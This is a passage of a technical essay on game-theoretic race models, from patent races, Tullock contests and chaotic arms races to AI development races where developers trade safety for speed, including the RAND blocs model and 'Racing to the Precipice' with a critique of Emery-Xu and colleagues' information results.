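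Suppose the leader has one step left and the laggard has two. If the leader wins this step, it receives 100. If it loses, the developers are level and it expects 25, so it has 75 at stake. The laggard expects 25 if it wins the step and nothing if it loses, so it has 25 at stake. The leader spends 14.1 and the laggard 4.7. The same method gives the other rows below.

| Steps left (leader, laggard) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort |
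|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 2, 2 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 1, 2 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| 1, 3 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

A laggard two steps behind makes almost no effort, because even if it won the next step, it would have to spend more money and would still probably lose the race. The leader then reduces its effort too, because it needs little to stay in front. Total effort falls from 50 in the level race to about 1.5.

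The theory of patent races found long ago that laggards become discouraged. Fudenberg and three co-authors showed in 1983 that a small head start can make a rival drop out if the rival cannot leapfrog the leader, but that competition can continue if leapfrogging is possible. Harris and Vickers (1987) studied races in which progress is uncertain, and found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites both papers as foundations, but it holds each laboratory's research share constant over time. This makes its calculations easier, but it leaves out how effort rises in a close race and falls after one side pulls ahead.

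Laggards behave very differently in the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, where a state far behind keeps racing after the leader has paused. The two models differ in what a competitor loses by going faster. In a research contest, a laggard uses up its effort whether it wins or loses, so effort isn't worthwhile when the chance of winning is small. In the moratorium model, racing harms a state only if a disaster follows, and a laggard that will probably lose is unlikely to cause one. AI developers face both kinds of loss. The need to spend heavily on computing should discourage those that are behind, but skipping a safety test saves money, so discouragement gives a laggard no reason to be careful.

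Discouragement also requires the laggard to know that it is behind. The result in the last row of the table therefore depends largely on the assumption of complete information.

### Research competition without linear demand

Models of commercial research often have linear best responses because they assume that demand falls in a straight line as price rises. Under linear demand, quantities are always strategic substitutes and prices are always strategic complements, as described earlier. Hattori and Tanaka (2019), in *A differential game analysis of R&D in oligopoly with differentiated goods*, drop this assumption and allow for strategic substitutes or complements under both quantity and price competition.

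Tullock's contest can arise from a simple nonlinear demand curve. If customers always spend a total of 100 on a product, its price is 100 divided by total output. If a firm produces e units at a cost of 1 each and its rival produces b, the firm earns 100e/(e + b) − e, which is the contest payoff. The firm's best output rises and then falls as its rival's output grows, so it responds to a rival's expansion by expanding if it is the larger firm and contracting if it is the smaller.

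In Hattori and Tanaka's model, firms invest over time to reduce their production costs. The authors compare firms that fix their whole investment plan at the outset with firms that take account of how rivals will react to changing costs. When one firm's research does not help another, the comparison depends on the type of strategic response:

- If outputs or prices are strategic substitutes, firms that anticipate reactions invest more at a given cost level. A firm with lower costs competes harder, its rivals retreat, and that retreat is an extra reward for research.
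- If they are strategic complements, such firms invest less, because lower costs provoke rivals into competing harder.

Under linear demand, quantity competitors always belong to the first group and price competitors to the second, but under general demand the kind of competition no longer determines which group they belong to.

Another result survives the change. In the long run, adding firms raises the industry's total research and either reduces research per firm or leaves it unchanged, whatever the form of demand. But this result reveals little about strategy, because steady-state research can be calculated without the firms' best responses. Costs in the model drift upwards unless research offsets the drift, so a steady state requires a fixed rate of improvement. If the drift is 0.1 and each firm gets a quarter of the benefit of its rivals' research, two firms must invest 0.08 each and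 five firms 0.05 each.

### When limits on resources make AI safer

The number of firms matters more in AI races, because developers also choose how much to spend on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, which the paper calls doom, but delays the arrival of AGI.

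When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. In a Tullock contest, total effort also rises with the number of developers. With a prize of 100, it rises from 50 with two identical developers to 80 with five, even though each developer's effort falls from 25 to 16.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet they race anyway. As a simplified example, suppose the winner of a race among n equal firms receives 1, there is a 10 percent chance of doom, and doom costs every firm 2. Each firm's expected payoff from AGI is then 0.9/n − 0.2, which is 0.25 with two firms, 0.025 with four and −0.02 with five. If one of the five firms quits and the danger stays the same, its expected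 payoff falls to −0.2, so it does better to stay in the race. Quitting removes its chance of the prize but doesn't protect it from a catastrophe. Dziuda gives the same explanation in a summary published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on the chance that AGI is disastrous once it arrives changes sign at the critical size. According to the Harris School, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each firm can then increase both safety and speed. In a crowded market, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

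A cap on computing power therefore delays AGI however many firms compete, but it makes the eventual AGI safer only when there are many. With few firms, the cap could make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda prefers to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The cutoff between few and many firms depends on whether firms expect to gain from AGI, which is harder for a regulator to learn than the number of firms.

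Commitment can also help: if one firm credibly commits to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. In a two-developer Tullock contest, a small commitment of this kind would not change an identical rival's effort, because the best response is flat at the equilibrium. The results presumably differ because the Tullock contest has no choice between speed and safety. The model also supports a cautious public project, which would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care.

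The advice to reduce the number of competitors is less secure than the rest. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels are possible. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one makes the players less reckless. Merging five laboratories into three would therefore increase the danger in this model, although it would reduce it in the 2026 model.

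## Paths over time: convergence, cycles and lasting leads

A race may never reach its equilibrium. In Richardson's linear equations, a race either settles at equilibrium without cycling or moves ever further from it. Nonlinear best responses allow other paths, including endless cycles and permanent leads.

### Replying to the rival's last effort

Consider two developers in a Tullock contest for a prize worth 1. Each unit of effort costs the first developer c₁ and the second c₂. In every round, each developer sees what its rival did in the previous round and plays the best response to it:

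next e₁ = √(e₂/c₁) − e₂

next e₂ = √(e₁/c₂) − e₁.

Efforts stay the same from round to round at the equilibrium, where e₁ = c₂/(c₁ + c₂)² and e₂ = c₁/(c₁ + c₂)². The slopes of the two best responses at this point determine whether efforts return to it after a small departure. The slopes are (c₂ − c₁)/(2c₁) for the first developer and (c₁ − c₂)/(2c₂) for the second. If costs differ, the low-cost developer's slope is positive and its rival's is negative.

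A change in the first developer's effort alters its rival's effort one round later and its own effort the round after that. Over those two rounds, the change is multiplied by the product of the slopes,

−(c₂ − c₁)²/(4c₁c₂).

The departure dies away if this number is between −1 and 0. Writing R for the ratio of the higher cost to the lower, the condition is (R − 1)² < 4R, or R² − 6R + 1 < 0, which holds as long as

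R < 3 + 2√2 ≈ 5.83.

With costs of 1 and 3, a small departure from equilibrium changes sign and shrinks to a third of its size every two rounds. With costs of 1 and 6, the departure grows, and the developers end up in a four-round cycle. The table shows this cycle for a prize of 100.

| Round | Low-cost developer's effort | High-cost developer's effort | Low-cost developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
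| 1 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 95% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 51% |
| 3 | 16.2 | 4.2 | 80% |
| 4 | 16.2 | 0.2 | 99% |

In round 1, both developers make little effort. The high-cost developer takes advantage of this by raising its effort to 4.2, which makes the race nearly even. The low-cost developer responds a round later with 16.2, its rival gives up, and the low-cost developer then relaxes because it has almost no competition. At the equilibrium, the low-cost developer's effort would be 12.2 and its rival's 2.0, and the low-cost developer would win 86 percent of the time. Over the cycle, it averages only 10.3 and wins 81 percent of the time, so the equilibrium does not predict even the averages correctly.

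When the ratio rises a little above 6.1, the cycle lengthens to eight rounds, and it keeps doubling as the ratio rises further. From about 6.2, the efforts can become chaotic: they never repeat, and tiny differences between two starting points grow until the paths have little in common. For example, at a ratio of 6.25, a low-cost developer that starts with an effort of 8 is at 0.54 after 20 rounds, while one that starts at 8.01 is at 0.31. Above 6.25, the low-cost developer can push its rival's effort to zero. The formula then breaks down because there is no best response to a rival that makes no effort, since any effort wins, however small. Chaos can therefore occur only in a narrow range of cost ratios, from about 6.2 to 6.25.

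These equations come from Tönu Puu's 1991 model of two firms, *Chaos in duopoly pricing*. Puu's firms sell in the constant-spending market described earlier, which is equivalent to a Tullock contest. *A characterisation of duopoly dynamics with frictions in production adjustments* calls Puu's work one of the first attempts to obtain realistic movements in production without shocks from outside the market. In *Heterogeneous duopoly with isoelastic demand function*, Tramontana (2010) gave the two firms different decision rules and still found two routes to complicated behaviour. In *Chaotic Dynamics in Contests* (Wärneryd, 2018), the same kind of short-sighted reply makes efforts chaotic in repeated contests. Wärneryd suggests that this is one reason people in contest experiments often fail to settle at the equilibrium.

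A race between identical developers can also become unstable if there are enough of them, so instability does not require the seemingly extreme cost ratio of nearly six. If n identical developers all reply at once, a shared departure from equilibrium is multiplied by −(n − 2)/2 each round, so it grows when there are five or more. For a prize of 100 and a cost of 1, five developers have an equilibrium effort of 16 each. If all five start at 17, their next efforts are about 14.5, 18.2 and 12.5. They overshoot because each developer cuts back in response to the others' high effort, and all of them do so at once.

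Slower adjustment, by contrast, keeps the equilibrium stable at higher cost ratios. If each of two developers moves only halfway from its last effort to its best response, the highest ratio at which the equilibrium is stable rises from 5.83 to 7 + 4√3, or about 13.9. If they adjust continuously, the equilibrium is stable at any ratio, although developers with unequal costs spiral towards it. The cycles therefore occur only when developers respond abruptly to old information and their best responses are curved.

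### Developers that look ahead

In the four-round cycle, each developer expects its rival's effort to stay the same as in the previous round, and is wrong every second round. A competent developer would soon notice this fixed pattern of errors. This is a serious objection to the model, in which developers never look ahead or learn from their mistakes.

The cycle disappears if each developer learns in a simple way, by responding to its rival's average effort over all past rounds. Each new round changes that average by less than the one before, so the developers adjust in smaller and smaller steps and the equilibrium becomes stable again.

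Reasoning about the rival's reasoning does not have the same effect. In the sequence 16.2, 4.2, 4.4, 0.2, each effort is the best response to the next, and the last is the best response to the first. A developer that knows only that its rival is rational, and that its rival knows the same about it, cannot rule out any of these efforts. The equilibrium requires each developer to be rational and also to forecast the other's effort correctly.

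Foresight on one side can turn the cycle into a lasting lead. Suppose the low-cost developer realises that its rival always responds to its last effort. It can then hold its own effort at about 16.7, where the rival's best response is zero, and earn about 83 per round, compared with 73 at the equilibrium and an average of 71 in the cycle. The cycle therefore lasts only if the low-cost developer doesn't notice this option. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms, each firm looks ahead and sets its pace with the other's later response in mind.

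### Chaotic arms races

Arms-race researchers had reached chaos by a different route some years before Puu. Saperstein published a model in *Nature* in 1984 in which a nation's response to its rival's arms rises and then falls. Measure the two arms levels, x and y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The equations are

next x = 4a·y(1 − y)

next y = 4b·x(1 − x),

where a and b measure how strongly the nations respond. Each nation arms most heavily when its rival is at one half.

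Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos Theory and Social Science*, list four kinds of behaviour for this curve. If a and b are equal, arms levels settle when the coefficient is below 0.75. They alternate between two values when it is between 0.75 and about 0.862, go through ever longer cycles up to about 0.892, and become chaotic above that. Saperstein wrote that in the chaotic range "initially neighbouring orbits diverge exponentially", so that prediction becomes impossible.

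The same equations can produce a permanent gap between identical nations. Let a = b = 0.8. If the nations start at 0.65 and 0.66, both end up alternating between 0.51 and 0.80, in step. If they start at 0.65 and 0.72, the first settles at 0.51 and the second at 0.80. The boundary is at 0.6875, which is an unstable equilibrium. This cannot happen in Richardson's equations, where the gap between two nations with equal coefficients and grievances always shrinks.

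*Chaos in the international arms race* (Grossmann and Mayer-Kress, 1989) also uses simple nonlinear models to study how nations build up arms. As in Saperstein's model, each nation's next level of arms depends on its rival's current level, and the outcome can be chaotic. According to Faber and Koppelaar, both papers leave open how closely their models correspond to real arms races.

The models are hard to test. A deterministic nonlinear process would put the data on a parabola, but errors and random disturbances in military budgets scatter the points. Faber and Koppelaar add that even a good fit would not explain why nations behave as they do. If each side's spending rises with the other's, both may be seeking dominance or trying to prevent it.

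Their strongest criticism is that researchers who applied chaos to arms races argued that war becomes inevitable once a race becomes unpredictable, even though no equation in Saperstein's model describes a decision to fight. The evidence that arms races lead to war is mixed. Wallace found such a link in 1979 for disputes between great powers from 1820 to 1965, but Houweling and Siccama challenged the finding two years later.

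Nonlinear models also differ on which races are erratic. In the Tullock contest, two developers cycle only if one has a large cost advantage. *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* studies a Richardson-type race with nonlinear, unequal responses, and finds complicated behaviour only if neither nation has an absolute advantage in both its level of arms and its ability to keep paying for them. Very small, well-timed changes to a parameter can then stabilise the race. Whether a close race or a lopsided one will be unstable therefore depends on the shape of the best-response curves, which nobody has measured for AI developers.

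### Slow reactions

Delays can produce cycles even if every response is linear. Faria and Martynyuk analyse a version of Richardson's model in which reaction and restraint both depend on arms levels a fixed time earlier. The delay covers the time needed to gather intelligence, debate in parliament and build factories.

For the race to be stable, restraint must still outweigh reaction (αβ > kl), and the delay must also be shorter than

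π[(α + β) − √((α + β)² − 4(αβ − kl))] / [4(αβ − kl)].

In the earlier example with k = l = 1 and α = β = 2, measured per year, the limit on the delay is π/6, or about six months. Without a delay, the total of the two arms levels returns to its equilibrium at a rate of 1 per year, and the gap between them closes at a rate of 3. The limit is π/2 divided by the faster rate, so the gap becomes unstable first and the nations take turns in the lead. Near the limit, a full swing lasts four times the delay, just as the cycle in the Tullock contest lasts four rounds.

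Hill, who may have been the first to add a delay to Richardson's equations, set the limit on that delay three times too high. In the example, Hill's limit would be about 19 months, so a race with a one-year delay would look stable when its swings were growing.

In a linear model, the swings grow forever once the delay passes the limit. Faria and Martynyuk show that nonlinear responses can contain them in a stable cycle. With other nonlinear responses, a large enough shock can destabilize the race even if the delay is slightly under the limit.

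Faria and Martynyuk conclude that there is a reaction time "beyond which peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it". This goes too far, since the result depends on each nation also being slow to react to its own arms. If restraint is immediate and only the view of the rival is late, a linear race that would settle without delays (αβ > kl) still settles however long the delay is, because each nation's restraint acts on its current arms and outweighs any reaction to old information. Being unable to cancel one's own orders, however, can destabilise such a race. For an AI developer, a data centre commissioned two years ago may therefore cause more instability than poor intelligence about competitors.

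Faria and Martynyuk also consider what they call incomplete information about the coefficients. If the race settles when the coefficients are constant, it remains stable when they vary by a small enough amount around those values. This is reassuring for a modeller with imperfect estimates, but it does not cover the case where nations do not know each other's motives.

### Tipping points

A tipping point separates conditions that lead back to balance from conditions that lead to a lasting gap. Saperstein's equations have one at 0.6875. For a simpler example, let g be the leader's advantage, and suppose that imitation reduces it by 0.2g per year while the benefits of being ahead increase it by 0.5g²/(1 + g²) per year. These benefits are negligible for a small lead, rise quickly for a moderate one and then level off.

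The two forces balance when g is 0, 0.5 or 2. A lead below 0.5 fades, and a lead above 0.5 grows until it reaches 2. If g is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two developers' capabilities, a leader less than 65 percent ahead loses its lead, while one further ahead ends up 7.4 times as capable as its rival. A temporary subsidy that lifts g from 0.4 to 0.6 would have a permanent effect. If imitation is faster than 0.25g per year, the upper balance point disappears and every lead fades.

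In the first of these cases, the outcome depends on the size of the lead, whereas in a linear model of the gap it can depend only on the strength of the feedbacks. The most detailed recent model of lasting leads in AI is almost entirely linear.

### RAND's competing blocs

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from RAND, models a leading and a following economic bloc after AI has become able to replace human workers. The model tracks three gaps between them: technology (T), deployment (D) and hardware (H). All are differences in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Once any outside advantage has faded, the gaps change at the rates

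dT/dt = s₁T + L × (the smaller of D and H)

dD/dt = s₂D + QT − B × (the excess of D over H, if any)

dH/dt = s₃H + MY,

where Y is the income gap. The table explains the feedback terms and gives the ranges from which Sytsma drew them.

| Term | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| s₂ | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
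| s₃ | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| L | Learning from deployed systems | 0 to 1 |
| Q | Extra deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| B | Drag on deployment from scarce hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| M | Hardware investment from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 |

A negative s₁ means the follower catches up through imitation, while a positive s₁ means better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, a simple form of intelligence explosion.

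If hardware is plentiful, the gaps close when s₁ + s₂ < 0 and s₁s₂ > LQ. The second condition means that the forces that erode a lead outweigh the feedback loop in which deployment improves the technology and better technology increases deployment. If hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly to where it is productive, the conditions become s₁ + s₃ + M < 0 and s₁(s₃ + M) > LM. The loop then works through income, because a richer leader buys more hardware, deploys more AI and learns more from it.

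For example, let all three self-feedbacks be −0.2, with L = Q = 0.3 and M = 0.05. With plentiful hardware, LQ is 0.09, which exceeds s₁s₂ at 0.04, so the gap widens and eventually doubles about every seven years. But deployment then outgrows the hardware supply. Once hardware is scarce, LM is 0.015, which is below s₁(s₃ + M) at 0.03, so the shortage makes the gap close, halving it about every 14 years. If L were above 0.6, the gap would widen despite the shortage, and the leader's larger stock of hardware would keep the follower from catching up.

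When hardware is plentiful, slow capital markets do not change the conditions. They delay the effect of a technological lead on income, but the lead keeps growing.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random, giving the leader an outside advantage for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. About 21 percent of the runs were stable, meaning the gaps would close. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The rest diverged more slowly.

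These shares are better evidence about the sampling ranges than about the future. Any positive s₁ breaks the stability conditions, whatever the other terms are, and s₁ is positive in 62.5 percent of draws from its range. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. Sytsma chose the half and the quarter for simplicity.

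Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive s₁. Of the other 82, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two from the loop between learning and deployment. An estimated 1,500 runs had a negative s₁, which implies that about 56 percent of those were stable and only 5 percent reached a hundredfold gap. For a reader who doubts that AI progress will feed on itself, the model is therefore evidence that extreme dominance is possible but unusual.

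The length of the outside advantage made almost no difference to whether the gaps closed. With fast capital, 20.4 percent of runs were stable after a 3-month advantage and 21.6 percent after a 24-month one, although the share reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 45.8 to 62.0 percent. This is because the equations are nearly linear, so doubling all the initial gaps doubles every later gap but cannot turn convergence into divergence. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a runaway lead would level off at a very large but finite size, as it does in the single-variable example.

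Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy package restricted the leader's computing power, learning and hardware investment. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5 percent of cases when s₁ was negative but only 6.2 percent when it was positive. The 67.5 percent figure comes from about 80 runs. A package that limited the leader's access to other markets prevented the gap in 14.5 and 0.6 percent of cases, respectively.

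Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The simulations support this for a fixed 20-year deadline, but the equations contain no threshold beyond which a lead becomes irreversible. Whenever it began, a policy that restored the stability conditions would eventually close any gap, while one that failed to restore them would only delay the gap's growth. Such a threshold requires curvature like that in the single-variable example.

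The blocs in this model also make no choices. Their savings rates are fixed, and the follower neither tries harder nor gives up when it falls behind. Choices about effort can be enough to make a lead last. In the research race described earlier, when the leader has one step left, a developer one step behind wins the race 12.5 percent of the time, and a developer two steps behind wins 0.6 percent of the time. If both developers always made equal efforts, those chances would be 25 and 12.5 percent.

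## Private knowledge of capability

A laggard gives up only if it knows it is behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how such knowledge affects safety in AI development and concludes that a race becomes more dangerous the more developers know about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

Developers in this model gain speed by giving up safety, and effort does not reduce their payoffs. Each developer's capability x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, independently of the others'. Each developer chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which gives it a score of x − s. The developer with the highest score wins, and its technology works with probability equal to its s and causes a disaster otherwise. A developer receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster, where η is enmity.

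Abandoning safety adds 1 to a developer's score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with reducing safety. If μ is 4, the most capable possible developer leads the least capable by four times what abandoning safety can add. All developers know μ and η. Each chooses its safety level once, so Fudenberg and Koh classify the model as static.

### Three states of knowledge

Take two developers, and suppose first that neither knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Both developers choose the same s, and each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − η)s, so the gain is ηs·ε/μ. The cost is ε/2, because the developer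 wins half the time and each win is now less safe. The two balance when

s = μ/(2η),

or at full safety if this is above 1.

Now suppose each developer knows only its own capability. In equilibrium the more capable one wins, so a developer with capability x wins with probability x/μ. Let s′ be the rate at which safety rises with capability. Scores then rise by 1 − s′ for each unit of capability, so a cut of ε lets a developer beat rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable than itself. The gain is ηs·ε/((1 − s′)μ) and the cost is ε·x/μ. Setting them equal gives ηs = x(1 − s′), which has the solution

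s = x/(1 + η),

again up to a limit of 1.

If both capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between them matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must accept a safety level of s − Δ. It receives s − Δ if it does so and (1 − η)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as ηs is no more than Δ, so the leader can safely choose

s = Δ/η,

or 1 if that is lower.

Averaging over all possible pairs gives the chance of disaster.

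| What developers know | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(2η), if μ < 2η | 0 |
| Own capability | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + η)), if μ < 1 + η | (1 + η)²/(3μ²) |
| Both capabilities | 1 − μ/(3η), if μ < η | η/μ − η²/(3μ²) |

The next table applies these formulas to three races.

| What developers know | η = 1, μ = 2 | η = 1, μ = 4 | η = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
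| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Own capability | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.778 |
| Both capabilities | 0.417 | 0.229 | 0.667 |

In all three, the race is safest when developers don't know their own capability. A developer that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, because it rarely wins anyway. Slightly stronger developers must then cut safety to stay ahead of it, which pushes still stronger developers to do the same. A developer that doesn't know its own capability can't know that it is weak, so it doesn't have this reason to cut safety.

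When capability matters a lot, public knowledge of capabilities is much riskier than private knowledge. If capabilities are private, the winner is reckless only if both developers are weak, and the probability of this falls as 1/μ². Public knowledge can produce a reckless winner whenever the two developers are close in capability, which has a probability that falls only as 1/μ. At η = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with private capabilities and 9.7 percent with public ones.

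### Why low enmity favours openness

The third race in the table reverses this ranking. When μ is small, the winner's capability averages 2μ/3 and the gap averages μ/3. At maximum enmity, the winner's safety is half its capability under private information and equals the gap under public information. Both average μ/3, so the two risks are equal for any μ up to 1. At η = 0.5, the winner's safety rises to two thirds of its capability under private information, but to twice the gap under public information.

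With public capabilities, falling enmity removes the leader's reason to cut corners, because the leader knows that a laggard that doesn't much mind losing will not take a large risk to win. With private capabilities, developers have a second reason to cut corners, unrelated to enmity. Weaker rivals choose lower safety levels, so a developer would rather win than leave the technology to one of them. Its safety level therefore stays below x, however small η is, unless x is above 1. At η = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 70 percent with private capabilities and 19 percent with public ones.

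The low risk figures for public capabilities depend on which equilibrium the developers reach. When η is below 1, the laggard's safety level is not fully determined, because it loses anyway. If it threatened to win with no safety, the leader would have to reduce its own safety to Δ. In the third race, the risk would then be 83 percent, higher than with private capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues' equilibrium is more reasonable, since a laggard that carried out this threat would regret winning.

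### More than two developers

With n developers, the safety level falls to μ/(nη) when no developer knows any capability, even its own, and to x/(1 + (n − 1)η) when each knows only its own. With public capabilities it is still Δ/η, but the average value of Δ, the gap between the top two developers, shrinks to μ/(n + 1). At η = 1 and μ = 2, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 0 to 60 percent with unknown capabilities, from 33 to 67 percent with private ones, and from 42 to 67 percent with public ones.

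Extra developers can make a race safer if capabilities are private and μ is large. At η = 1 and μ = 8, the risk is 2.1 percent with two developers and 1.6 percent with five. Only weak developers take risks in this case, and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Armstrong and colleagues still prefer merging teams in general, because splitting them would help only if the new teams forgot each other's capabilities.

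### The jump in the chance of winning

In this model, the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. If two scores are almost equal, the developer that is behind can win by cutting safety slightly. A developer's best response is therefore discontinuous, because it cuts safety just enough to beat its rival for as long as winning is worth the risk, and then stops competing altogether.

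The 2018 post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* identifies this jump as the source of the race to the bottom. An infinitesimal increase in danger buys a finite increase in the chance of winning, so it is always worth taking. If the chance of winning rises smoothly instead, a developer should move resources from safety to speed only when

(relative fall in the chance of a safe result) / (relative rise in the chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

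Suppose a developer can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 51 percent by lowering its chance of a safe result from 80 to 79 percent. In relative terms, the chance of winning rises by 2 percent and the chance of a safe result falls by 1.25 percent, so the ratio of the fall to the rise is 0.625. The developer should make the change only if losing to a rival would leave it worse off than winning by more than 62.5 percent of what it expects from winning. That loss depends on the rival's safety as well as on enmity. Against a careful rival it can be negative, in which case the developer should put more into safety.

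The post also points out that doubt about a rival's capability smooths the jump. A commenter on the post took this to be the real reason ignorance is safe in the 2013 model. The commenter argued that actual races have few such jumps, so letting developers know more about each other is probably harmless. This argument explains why removing the jump should lower the risk, but a model with luck in it is needed to settle whether information would still be harmful.

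### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. In the abstract of their 2016 journal version, Armstrong and colleagues made their advice conditional on the results persisting in more realistic models. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, supply one. They keep the capabilities, safety levels and payoffs for two developers, but replace the jump with a logistic contest success function. With scores k₁ = x₁ − s₁ and k₂ = x₂ − s₂, the first developer wins with probability

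P₁ = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

and its expected payoff is

s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂(1 − P₁).

Here m is decisiveness. When m is 0, each developer has an even chance of winning. As m approaches infinity, the developer with the higher score becomes certain to win, and the model reduces to the 2013 model. At m = 6, a developer level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 65 percent by cutting its safety by 0.1. The σ in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model is 1/m, so their two cases correspond to m = 10 and m = 5.

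Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when developers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a technology is the next version of an existing one.

Let F(x) be the chance that a developer with capability x beats a randomly drawn rival when both choose the same safety level. If neither developer knows any capability, both choose

s = μ / (2η[F(μ) − F(0)]).

If each knows only its own, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the equilibrium as

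s(x) = (integral of F(c)^η from minus infinity to x) / F(x)^η.

Both formulas have an upper limit of 1, and both reduce to the 2013 results when the higher score always wins, because F(x) is then x/μ.

If capabilities are public, each developer compares the same gain and cost as before. A small cut in safety raises the leader's chance of winning, P, at the rate mP(1 − P), and makes each of its wins less safe. Writing s and s* for the safety levels of the leader and the laggard, the two conditions are

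s − (1 − η)s* = 1/(m(1 − P))

s* − (1 − η)s = 1/(mP).

Two equally capable developers each choose a safety level of 2/(mη), up to the limit of 1. In the 2013 model, they would choose no safety. The table shows the effect of a known capability gap when η = 1 and m = 6.

| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Disaster risk | Risk without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
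| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 62% | 63% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 71% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 78% | 37% | 25% |

Luck makes close races safer, because a small cut in safety no longer guarantees a win, but it makes lopsided races more dangerous, because a competitor that is far behind can sometimes win by neglecting safety.

As the effect of luck shrinks to zero, these conditions lead to the equilibrium that Armstrong and colleagues chose, in which the leader's safety is Δ/η. This is another reason to prefer that equilibrium to the one with the reckless threat.

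### Does luck make openness safer?

Emery-Xu and colleagues' main finding is that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in decisive races. In their plot of the risk for μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private knowledge is riskier until m reaches about 6, after which public knowledge is riskier.

They explain this by which developers create the danger. When capabilities are public, most of it comes from pairs who know they are close. If the race is decisive, each can gain a lot from a small cut in safety, but a little luck removes much of that gain, so safety recovers quickly as m falls. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak developers, who don't know whether their rival is close. Their incentives change more slowly, so private races stay dangerous at levels of luck where public races have already become safer.

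The crossing comes from a mistake in the formula for private knowledge, although the explanation given for it is plausible. When μ is almost zero, the developers are equally capable and have nothing to keep private, so all three cases should give the same answer. With η = 1 and m = 4, developers choose a safety level of 0.5 whether they know nothing about capabilities or everything, but the private formula gives 0.347. This isn't an equilibrium, because a developer whose rival chooses 0.347 can raise its expected payoff from 0.173 to 0.179 by choosing 0.45. The formula solves a different game, in which the higher score always wins and the rival's capability comes from the wider distribution F.

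Solving the game numerically from its payoffs gives a different ranking. The table uses the parameters of Emery-Xu and colleagues' figure.

| Decisiveness | Nothing known | Own capability (published formula) | Own capability (solved from the payoffs) | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36% | about 23% | 31% |
| m = 10 | 11% | 47% | about 42% | 52% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

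Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge on both sides of the reported crossing. Luck lowers the risk, as critics of the jump expected, but doesn't make information harmless. At these parameters, the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues does not support their advice that openness about capabilities is beneficial in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. These models better support openness in the case Armstrong and colleagues found, where enmity is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners.

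Two of Emery-Xu and colleagues' other conclusions hold at the values in the table. Risk rises between m = 4 and m = 10 whatever the developers know, although it then falls slightly as luck disappears if both capabilities are public. Risk is also still lowest under ignorance, which Emery-Xu and colleagues regard as a lower bound on what real states would know.

### The cutoff without luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues also state when public knowledge is riskier in a fully decisive race. Their condition is

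μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η).

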